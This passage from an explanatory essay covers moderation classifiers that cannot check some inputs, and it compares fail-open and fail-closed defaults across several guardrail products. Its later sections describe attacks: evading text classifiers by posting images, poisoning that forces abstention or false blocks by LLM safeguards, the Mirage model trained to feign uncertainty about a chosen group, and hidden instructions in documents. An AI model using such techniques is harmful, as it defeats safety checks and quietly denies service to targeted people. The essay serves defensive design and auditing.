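The result no longer includes the small scores for the seven unchecked categories. A researcher might want to keep such numbers in a separate log, but they should not be in a field called "score".

The frame is unsafe overall because OpenAI flagged it for violence. Suppose a site for film fans permits violence and ignores that flag. Every remaining flag in OpenAI's format is false, so the frame would appear safe, but its status is unknown under Kleene's rule because nobody has checked it for hate.

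The request that combined "I want to kill them!" with a photograph of a crowd would have two entries for hate. One would give the sentence the status "assessed" and a score of about 0.011, and the other would give the photograph the status "unchecked" and no score.

A developer can write a program to build this record without waiting for OpenAI. The program lists the parts of a request, creates an entry for each pairing of a harm with a part, and marks as unchecked the pairings that OpenAI's documentation excludes. It then sends each part separately and copies the scores into the remaining entries. It should also send the whole request together, since a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful in combination, and record that result in its own entry with the combination listed as the part. The program can check its entries against the lists of applied input types.

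The record is longer than OpenAI's. A post with a caption and ten images would need 143 entries for OpenAI's 13 categories, before counting combinations. A shorter format could leave out some entries, as long as a missing entry means "unchecked". If it meant "safe", a fault that deleted half the record would make the post look safer.

### Different views for different people

Most users do not need 143 entries. Someone whose post is on hold needs to know whether the site found a violation or couldn't check the post. "We couldn't check this file automatically, so a person will look at it" is accurate and doesn't accuse anyone. The site need not say which harms its classifier cannot detect, although determined attackers can find that out by trying. It should not tell readers that a post has "passed all checks" if some checks never ran.

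Reviewers need to know which checks were not run and why. Trend Micro, a security company, makes a tool that opens suspicious files in an isolated environment and gives each a risk level. According to Trend Micro's *Possible Reasons for Analysis Failure*, a grey icon in the risk column means the tool has not analysed the sample, so a reviewer won't mistake it for low risk. The page also lists an action to take for each reason an analysis failed. For example, if the tool could not open an encrypted file, the reviewer should check the list of passwords. A moderation queue could similarly show "Hate: not checked, image unsupported. Read any words in the picture."

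Human decisions need the same record. A reviewer who receives the war-film frame because of its violence score may check only the violence before approving the frame. If the site then marks the whole post as safe, it will be labeling an unchecked category as safe. The reviewer's entry should therefore list the harms he or she considered.

The review queue should name the harm that went unchecked as well as the component that failed. A reviewer who sees "text extraction failed" may not realise that the hate classifier depends on the extracted text. Similarly, one of the pilots of flight 1951 remarked during the approach that a radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed, but neither their in-flight manuals nor their training explained what this would do to the autothrottle.

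Auditors need totals for each status and reason. AWS's *S3 object scan status metrics in CloudWatch* lists separate counts of completed, failed and skipped scans, and divides the skipped ones into unsupported files and missing permissions. This helps because a customer can fix a permission in minutes but may have to wait years before a file is supported. For the site with a million items, a summary would show 8,000 flagged, 792,000 assessed and not flagged, and 200,000 unchecked because of their modality. An auditor could calculate Manski's bounds from those three numbers.

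Auditors also need to see earlier results. If a site rechecks its old images after a provider adds support for them, it should add new, dated entries instead of overwriting the old ones. Otherwise an auditor who asks why the site published an image will find a high hate score that did not exist when the image was published. The investigators of flight 1951 could work out the missing labels by testing the autothrottle, but a site may no longer have access to last year's classifier.

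### Gaps that the system does not know about

A status field can record only what the system has detected. GuardDuty skips password-protected files and returns UNSUPPORTED, but some customers encrypt their files before uploading them. According to AWS's *Supportability of Amazon S3 features*, GuardDuty cannot detect this encryption, so it scans the encrypted data as an ordinary file and does not return UNSUPPORTED unless the file exceeds a quota. The scan finishes, and its status is correct given what GuardDuty can detect, but it provides no information about the original file.

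Boeing's figures suggest that silent failures can be common even in a carefully engineered system. The company estimated that in 2008 these aircraft had 2,075 incidents in which a radio altimeter showed an error message or did not work, and 456 in which one gave a wrong height without any warning. About 18% of the incidents were silent. Built-in tests did not help much, and the left altimeter computer from flight 1951 passed its self-test after the crash.

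An independent source can catch some of these errors. From 2006, new 737s had autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters and did not switch to its landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. The Dutch Safety Board found that this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because in one test with both autopilots engaged the engines still went to idle. A site that moderates images could extract the words from each one, run them through a text classifier and compare the result with the image classifier's. A large difference would show that at least one classifier was wrong, but two classifiers trained on similar data may miss the same memes.

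A site can also test the whole system with items whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it sends five hateful memes through the normal process and all five come back as "assessed" with low scores. Either this was a very unlikely result or the classifier can't detect memes of that kind. A classifier with 90% recall and independent errors would miss all five only once in 100,000 attempts. The site could then change the validation field and mark similar memes as unchecked.

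## What to do with an input that could not be checked

Once a site has marked those memes as unchecked, it still has to decide whether to publish them (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

Computer security has long favoured failing closed. Fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975, holds that a system should refuse access unless it has a specific reason to allow it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. One reason for the principle is that people complain when a system wrongly refuses them, whereas wrongly granted access may go unnoticed.

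That argument carries over to moderation, since the author of a blocked post can appeal, but no one complains when a check fails to run. However, refusing has much worse consequences in moderation than at an emergency exit. If a site blocked every unchecked image in the million-item example, it would wrongly block about 32 images for each harm it prevented.

### Defaults in current software

OpenAI uses "fail-safe" to mean nearly the opposite. Its Guardrails library lets developers attach checks to an AI model's inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the default is "Fail-Safe Mode", in which the program continues if a check cannot run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name. The result has `tripwire_triggered` set to false, just as it would for content that passed. In "Fail-Secure Mode", the library raises an error instead. Makers of electric locks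 use the terms similarly. A fail-safe lock opens when the power goes out so that people can leave, and a fail-secure lock stays shut.

The source code in OpenAI's *Runtime* shows that when a check fails to run, the library also sets `execution_failed` to true in the result and attaches the original error. But the quickstart does not mention this field when it explains the default, and its sample program prints the model's answer unless a check was triggered. Mend's *Error handling*, which documents a similar library with the same default, tells developers to inspect `execution_failed`.

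Even the strict mode covers only checks that start and then fail. OpenAI's library runs only the checks whose media type matches the data, and the others leave no result. If none match, the library returns an empty list without an error. A program that searches that list for a triggered check will find none and continue.

Microsoft also fails open and tells developers to look for the error object that its filter returns. They cannot rely on the `finish_reason` field, which shows whether the filter removed anything. In Microsoft's sample response for a failed check, that field is "length", a value that also appears in responses that passed every filter.

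Products that use the same classifier, such as Model Armor, can have opposite defaults for inputs it could not check. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips Model Armor and continues if the service is unreachable, returns an error or is not available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models, blocks attachments that Model Armor could not scan and returns the reason, such as a file over the 4 MB limit. Developers can exempt attachments sent only as links, but LiteLLM still blocks when Model Armor itself fails.

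AISIX, another program that sits between applications and AI models, changed its default from open to closed in version 0.11.0. Its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, describes separate settings for inputs and outputs on most types of check. It also warns that an old setting, `fail_open`, used to have no effect on keyword filters but now does. After an upgrade, any keyword filter with `fail_open` already set to true will let unreadable content through.

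| Software | Default when a check fails | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Continue | `execution_failed` is true |
| Microsoft's content filter | Continue | Error object in the response |
| Model Armor in Google Cloud's agent platform | Continue | Developer must turn on logging to see screening results |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | Block | Error message with the reason |
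| AISIX, from version 0.11.0 | Block | Error saying that the check could not evaluate the content |

### Converting the input and checking again

A site can often avoid choosing between allowing an unchecked input and blocking it by converting the input into a form its classifier supports. It can extract the words from an image, translate a message or split a long text into pieces. Each conversion takes time and computing power and introduces its own errors.

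Text extraction detects only harm expressed in words, so it will miss a racist caricature without a caption. The software may also misread handwriting or distorted letters. An empty result could mean that the image contains no words or that the software failed to read them, so the site should not record it as clean.

Translation can lose slang, euphemisms and threats that depend on local knowledge. A word too rare for the classifier to recognize may also be mistranslated, and if the English version sounds harmless, it will get a low score.

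Splitting a text helps when harmless text would otherwise dilute a harmful passage, but it also raises the number of false alarms. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 pieces of 256 words each. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it will flag at least one piece in 72% of such texts that are harmless. Splitting can also divide a threat between two pieces unless the pieces overlap, and a harm that builds up over several pages may not be visible in any single piece.

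The site takes a further risk if it checks the converted copy and then delivers the original. *Guardrail Behavior* describes audio transcripts containing bytes that AISIX cannot decode. AISIX replaces those bytes with a placeholder before scanning, so the scan covers only the rest, but the user would receive the original bytes. If the relevant check is set to fail closed, AISIX refuses to deliver such a transcript. For streamed chat answers, it instead rebuilds the answer from the text it has decoded, so anything it can't read never reaches the user. A moderation site could do the same with a picture of a typed message by publishing the extracted words instead of the picture.

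Even an imperfect conversion can be worthwhile. Suppose that 60% of the harmful images in the million-item example are harmful because of the words in them, and the software reads the words correctly in 80% of those. The site's text classifier makes no mistakes on text it receives intact, so it catches 48% of all harmful images. Suppose also that misreadings cause it to flag 4% of harmless images. An image that passes then has a 1.6% probability of being harmful, down from 3%.

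A site with enough reviewers would gain nothing from the conversion. With the losses used earlier (100 for a missed harm, 5 for a wrongful block and 1 for a review), review is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 1% and 80%, and both the flagged and the unflagged images fall in that range. Recall would have to reach about 69% before the site could safely publish the unflagged images without review. For a site without reviewers, though, the conversion cuts the average loss per image from 3 to about 1.75, not counting the cost of running it.

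### Limiting, blocking and logging

Another choice is to accept the input but limit how it can be used. A site can publish an unchecked image without recommending it to strangers. A company that runs an AI model can let the model answer a question about an unchecked document but prevent it from sending emails or making payments, so that instructions hidden in the document can do less damage. These limits also make the service worse for everyone whose unchecked input was harmless.

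Suppose an image that the site does not recommend reaches a fifth of its usual audience, so that a missed harm counts as a loss of 20 instead of 100, and suppose that limiting a harmless image counts as a loss of 0.5. For a site without reviewers, limiting an image has a lower expected loss than allowing it when the probability of harm is above about 0.6%, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when the probability is below about 18%. This assumes that the damage depends on the size of the audience, so limiting would not help with a threat in a private message, where the audience is one person.

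Blocking protects the audience best, but how much it harms an honest user depends on what they can do next. An error such as "attachment exceeds the 4 MB limit" lets them send a smaller file, whereas a bare refusal may lead them to give up. Blocking as little as possible also helps. Some applications resend the whole conversation to the AI model with every new message. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that if a check covers the whole conversation, one old message that matches a rule will keep blocking the session even when the new messages are clean. AISIX therefore has an option to check only the latest turn.

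Allowing an input and logging it carries the same risk at first as allowing it without a log, but the log lets the site check the content later. Suppose the classifier is down for an hour, and posts get a tenth of their views in that hour. If the site checks them all once the classifier recovers, the loss from a missed harm falls from 100 to about 10. Blocking then has the lower expected loss only if the probability of harm exceeds 5/15, or 33%. Allowing and logging makes less sense if the site won't be able to check the content later, or if the content does its damage at once.

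Logs also do not always show when an input went unchecked. AISIX usually records a reason when it fails open, but an empty field does not prove that a check took place. For example, AISIX never checks files uploaded through one of its routes, whatever the settings, and its usage records do not mark those files as unchecked.

### When a fixed default becomes wrong

The table shows the total expected loss, in thousands, from each of these choices for the images in the million-item example, before and after the people who wrote 6,000 harmful texts start posting them as images. It uses the assumptions above.

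| Action on unchecked images | Original month (3% harmful) | After the switch (5.8% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 600 | 1,200 |
| Block all | 970 | 970 |
| Extract words and block what the classifier flags | 351 | 471 |
| Publish all but recommend none | 217 | 337 |
| Review all | 200 | 206 |

For a site that can only allow or block, the switch takes images past the 4.8% threshold. Whichever default the site keeps will therefore be wrong in one of the two months, even though the classifier and the site's rules are the same in both.

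The other three actions rank in the same order in both months. Text extraction holds up well because the attackers' 6,000 new images all consist of words, and the software reads 80% of them correctly. Attackers could respond by distorting the letters, as email spammers did.

The threshold also depends on the harm. In general, blocking is cheaper than allowing when the probability of harm exceeds

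cost of a wrongful block ÷ (cost of a missed harm + cost of a wrongful block)

If the site gives a missed harm a weight of 10,000, as it might for child sexual abuse material, it should block an input once the probability of harm reaches one in 2,000. For a mild insult, where the weight might be 20, it should allow any input with a probability below 20%. A single switch for the whole system, like the one in OpenAI's Guardrails library, cannot suit both cases. AISIX lets an operator choose separately for each check.

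Why a text went unchecked also matters. If an outage interrupts checks on ordinary texts, of which 1% are harmful, a site without reviewers should let them through. But attackers may notice or cause the outage and send more harmful texts. Adding 395 harmful texts to 10,000 ordinary unchecked ones would raise the probability that a text is harmful to 4.8%, enough to make blocking the better choice.

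A site can keep up with such changes by reviewing a random sample each month and setting its policy based on the result. A sample of 1,000 images might not show whether to allow or block, since the 95% interval after the switch, 4.5% to 7.4%, includes the threshold. But a wrong choice matters less near the threshold, where allowing and blocking cost about the same. At 4.5%, blocking costs only 0.28 more per image than allowing.

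### Languages that classifiers handle badly

Failing closed, or blocking every input the classifier could not check, would most often block people whose language the classifier supports poorly. In an earlier example, a classifier returns a result for 99% of English messages and 40% of Zulu ones. If a site that received 95,000 English messages and 5,000 Zulu ones failed closed, it would block 950 messages in English and 3,000 in Zulu.

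The thresholds would often prevent this. If 1% of the unanswered Zulu messages are harmful, allowing one has an expected harm of 1 and blocking it has an expected harm of 4.95, so a site without reviewers should allow it. The thresholds can also account for the greater burden on Zulu speakers. An English speaker can usually rephrase a blocked message, while someone who writes only Zulu may have no other way to send it. If a wrongful block counts as 20 instead of 5, the site should block only when more than 16.7% of the unanswered messages are harmful.

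But failing open also harms people, often the same people whom failing closed harms, since abuse in Zulu is mostly aimed at readers of Zulu. In a post on Microsoft's developer forum, *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) wanted to block a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting that the AI model did not recognise as sensitive, but the filter kept returning an error. With an error on every request, an application that failed closed would have stopped working, and one that failed open would have run unfiltered.

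Either default treats these users worse than English speakers, so a site that serves many of them should pay for translation or for reviewers who read their language.

### Too many reviews

Reviewing everything appears to have a low cost in the table, but at a minute each, 200,000 images would take about 3,300 hours a month, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers. As the queue grows, posts wait longer and tired reviewers make more mistakes, so the cost of a review rises. If it rises to 4, review has the lowest cost only when the probability of harm is between 4% and 20%, so images with a 3% probability should go through without review.

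A site with few reviewers should give them the cases where a review saves the most. The saving is the cost of the cheaper automatic action minus the cost of the review. It is largest at the 4.8% threshold, rather than for the images most likely to be harmful, because the site can simply block an image with a 97% probability of harm.

In the example, text extraction flags 10,640 of the 200,000 images, and 27% of those are harmful. Reviewing a flagged image saves about 2.65, compared with 0.65 for an image that passed. Reviewing all the flagged images would take about 180 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The site could publish the rest without recommending them.

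### Attackers who want a check to fail

Abstention also gives attackers a way to disrupt a service. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies systems that abstain unless they can guarantee that small changes to an input would not alter the classifier's answer. An attacker who tampers with training can plant a hidden trigger that makes the system abstain. The work then passes to a fallback, such as a human operator, which is costly and may fail. The paper concludes that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because tests on ordinary inputs will understate how often it could be needed. It also recommends a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain.

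*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a related attack that uses false alarms. The attacker uses specially written prompts or corrupted training data to make a safeguard block a legitimate user's requests. According to the paper, the user could remove the threat by inspecting their own software and configuration files, but a user whose requests suddenly stop working may not think to look there.

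Failing closed is still the better default despite these attacks, because if a site failed open, an attacker who can make a check fail could publish anything. But the site should block only the content it could not check. An attacker gains nothing if the site blocks just the unreadable file they uploaded, but if it blocks the whole group conversation or shared document containing that file, one person can block other people's content.

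Attackers can also use up shared resources, such as reviewers' time. Someone who uploaded 200,000 unreadable files would double the queue in the example. Limiting the number of unreviewed files per account would help, though attackers can open more accounts. The site could also give priority to accounts with a long record of harmless posts, but honest newcomers would then wait longer.

### Whether to publish the gaps

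Documentation that tells developers what a classifier cannot check tells attackers too. A provider might therefore prefer to keep its coverage secret.

Research on people who adapt to a classifier gives some reason to doubt that keeping its rule secret helps. In the model studied by Shao and colleagues, people alter their features to gain acceptance, and the decision-maker learns the truth about each person after deciding. If people know the current rule and see that no alteration would get them accepted, they leave their features alone. If the rule is secret, they respond to an average of past rules and may alter their features for nothing, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn from its mistakes. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the weight people give to old rules. A γ of 0.9 means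 roughly ten times as many mistakes. Another possible factor is the number of different sets of original features that people can alter to look the same.

The result depends on the decision-maker learning the truth every time. A site that never examines its unchecked images does not learn from them, whether or not its coverage is public.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy can be to reveal only part of the truth about a classifier's rule. In one example, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and the rest can imitate them at a cost of three quarters of what acceptance is worth. If everyone knows that the rule accepts whoever looks qualified, the unqualified will imitate the qualified, and the rule will be right only two thirds of the time. If applicants instead know only that the rule is equally likely to be that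 one or one that accepts nobody, imitation has a 50% chance of success. That isn't worth the cost, so the unqualified don't try and the rule makes no mistakes.

Uncertainty works in that example because the disguise takes a lot of resources. Turning a message into an image takes a few seconds. If publication is worth 100 times that effort to an abusive user, the user will try it whenever the chance of success is above 1%, and will soon learn whether it works. Secrecy might protect this gap if exploiting it took more effort.

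Cohen and colleagues also discuss telling people which features a classifier ignores, as when a lender says that it does not consider collateral. The lender's statement gives applicants no reason to change their collateral, but a site that publishes its classifier's coverage and says it ignores pictures gives abusive users a reason to use them. The remedy is to stop treating unchecked pictures as safe. If the site extracts the text from pictures or has people review them, an attacker gains much less from knowing that the classifier can't assess them. Developers need the coverage list to arrange this, and attackers can register as developers, so a provider cannot realistically inform only the honest ones. A site can still keep some details secret, such as how it chooses pictures for review.

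### Refusing people on purpose

A dishonest operator could use abstention to block people without openly rejecting them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a certain group. Rejecting them outright might attract regulators, so the lender has its model report that it is "uncertain" about them and puts them through a long review that many will abandon. A moderation site could similarly hold its critics' posts as "could not be checked".

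Rabanser and colleagues show that this is technically easy. Their attack, Mirage, trains a model to lower its confidence for a chosen group while still predicting the right answer. In a test on loan data, they targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The training aimed for 60% confidence in the correct answer for this group, although the model was right about 94% of the time. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%, so an accuracy audit would not have found the attack.

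A calibration audit can detect an underconfident model, because such a model is right much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor supply test cases and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The operator would use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that the results came from its actual model without revealing the model.

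The proofs are practical for small models. They took 0.42 seconds per case on the loan data, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image for a model that judges ages from faces. A test with 1,000 faces would take almost four days. The auditor's cases must also include enough people from the targeted group, which is difficult if nobody knows which group the operator has chosen.

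Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of abuse. This is a serious limitation for harm classifiers, because they can be poorly calibrated without any attack. The attack on the loan model raised its average calibration gap from about 1 percentage point to 3, while the four guard models that Hu tested had an average gap of 13 points without being attacked. An auditor would have to require better calibration before looking for groups in which the model is less confident than it should be.

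Gaps in checking are easier to audit when a site declares them. If a site says it held a post because the file was too large or the format unsupported, anyone with the file can check that reason against the published limits. This is another argument for publishing the limits and for requiring a specific reason for every hold. An auditor should also compare how long different groups wait for review, because an operator whose classifier reports unchecked inputs accurately could still leave its critics' posts at the bottom of the queue.
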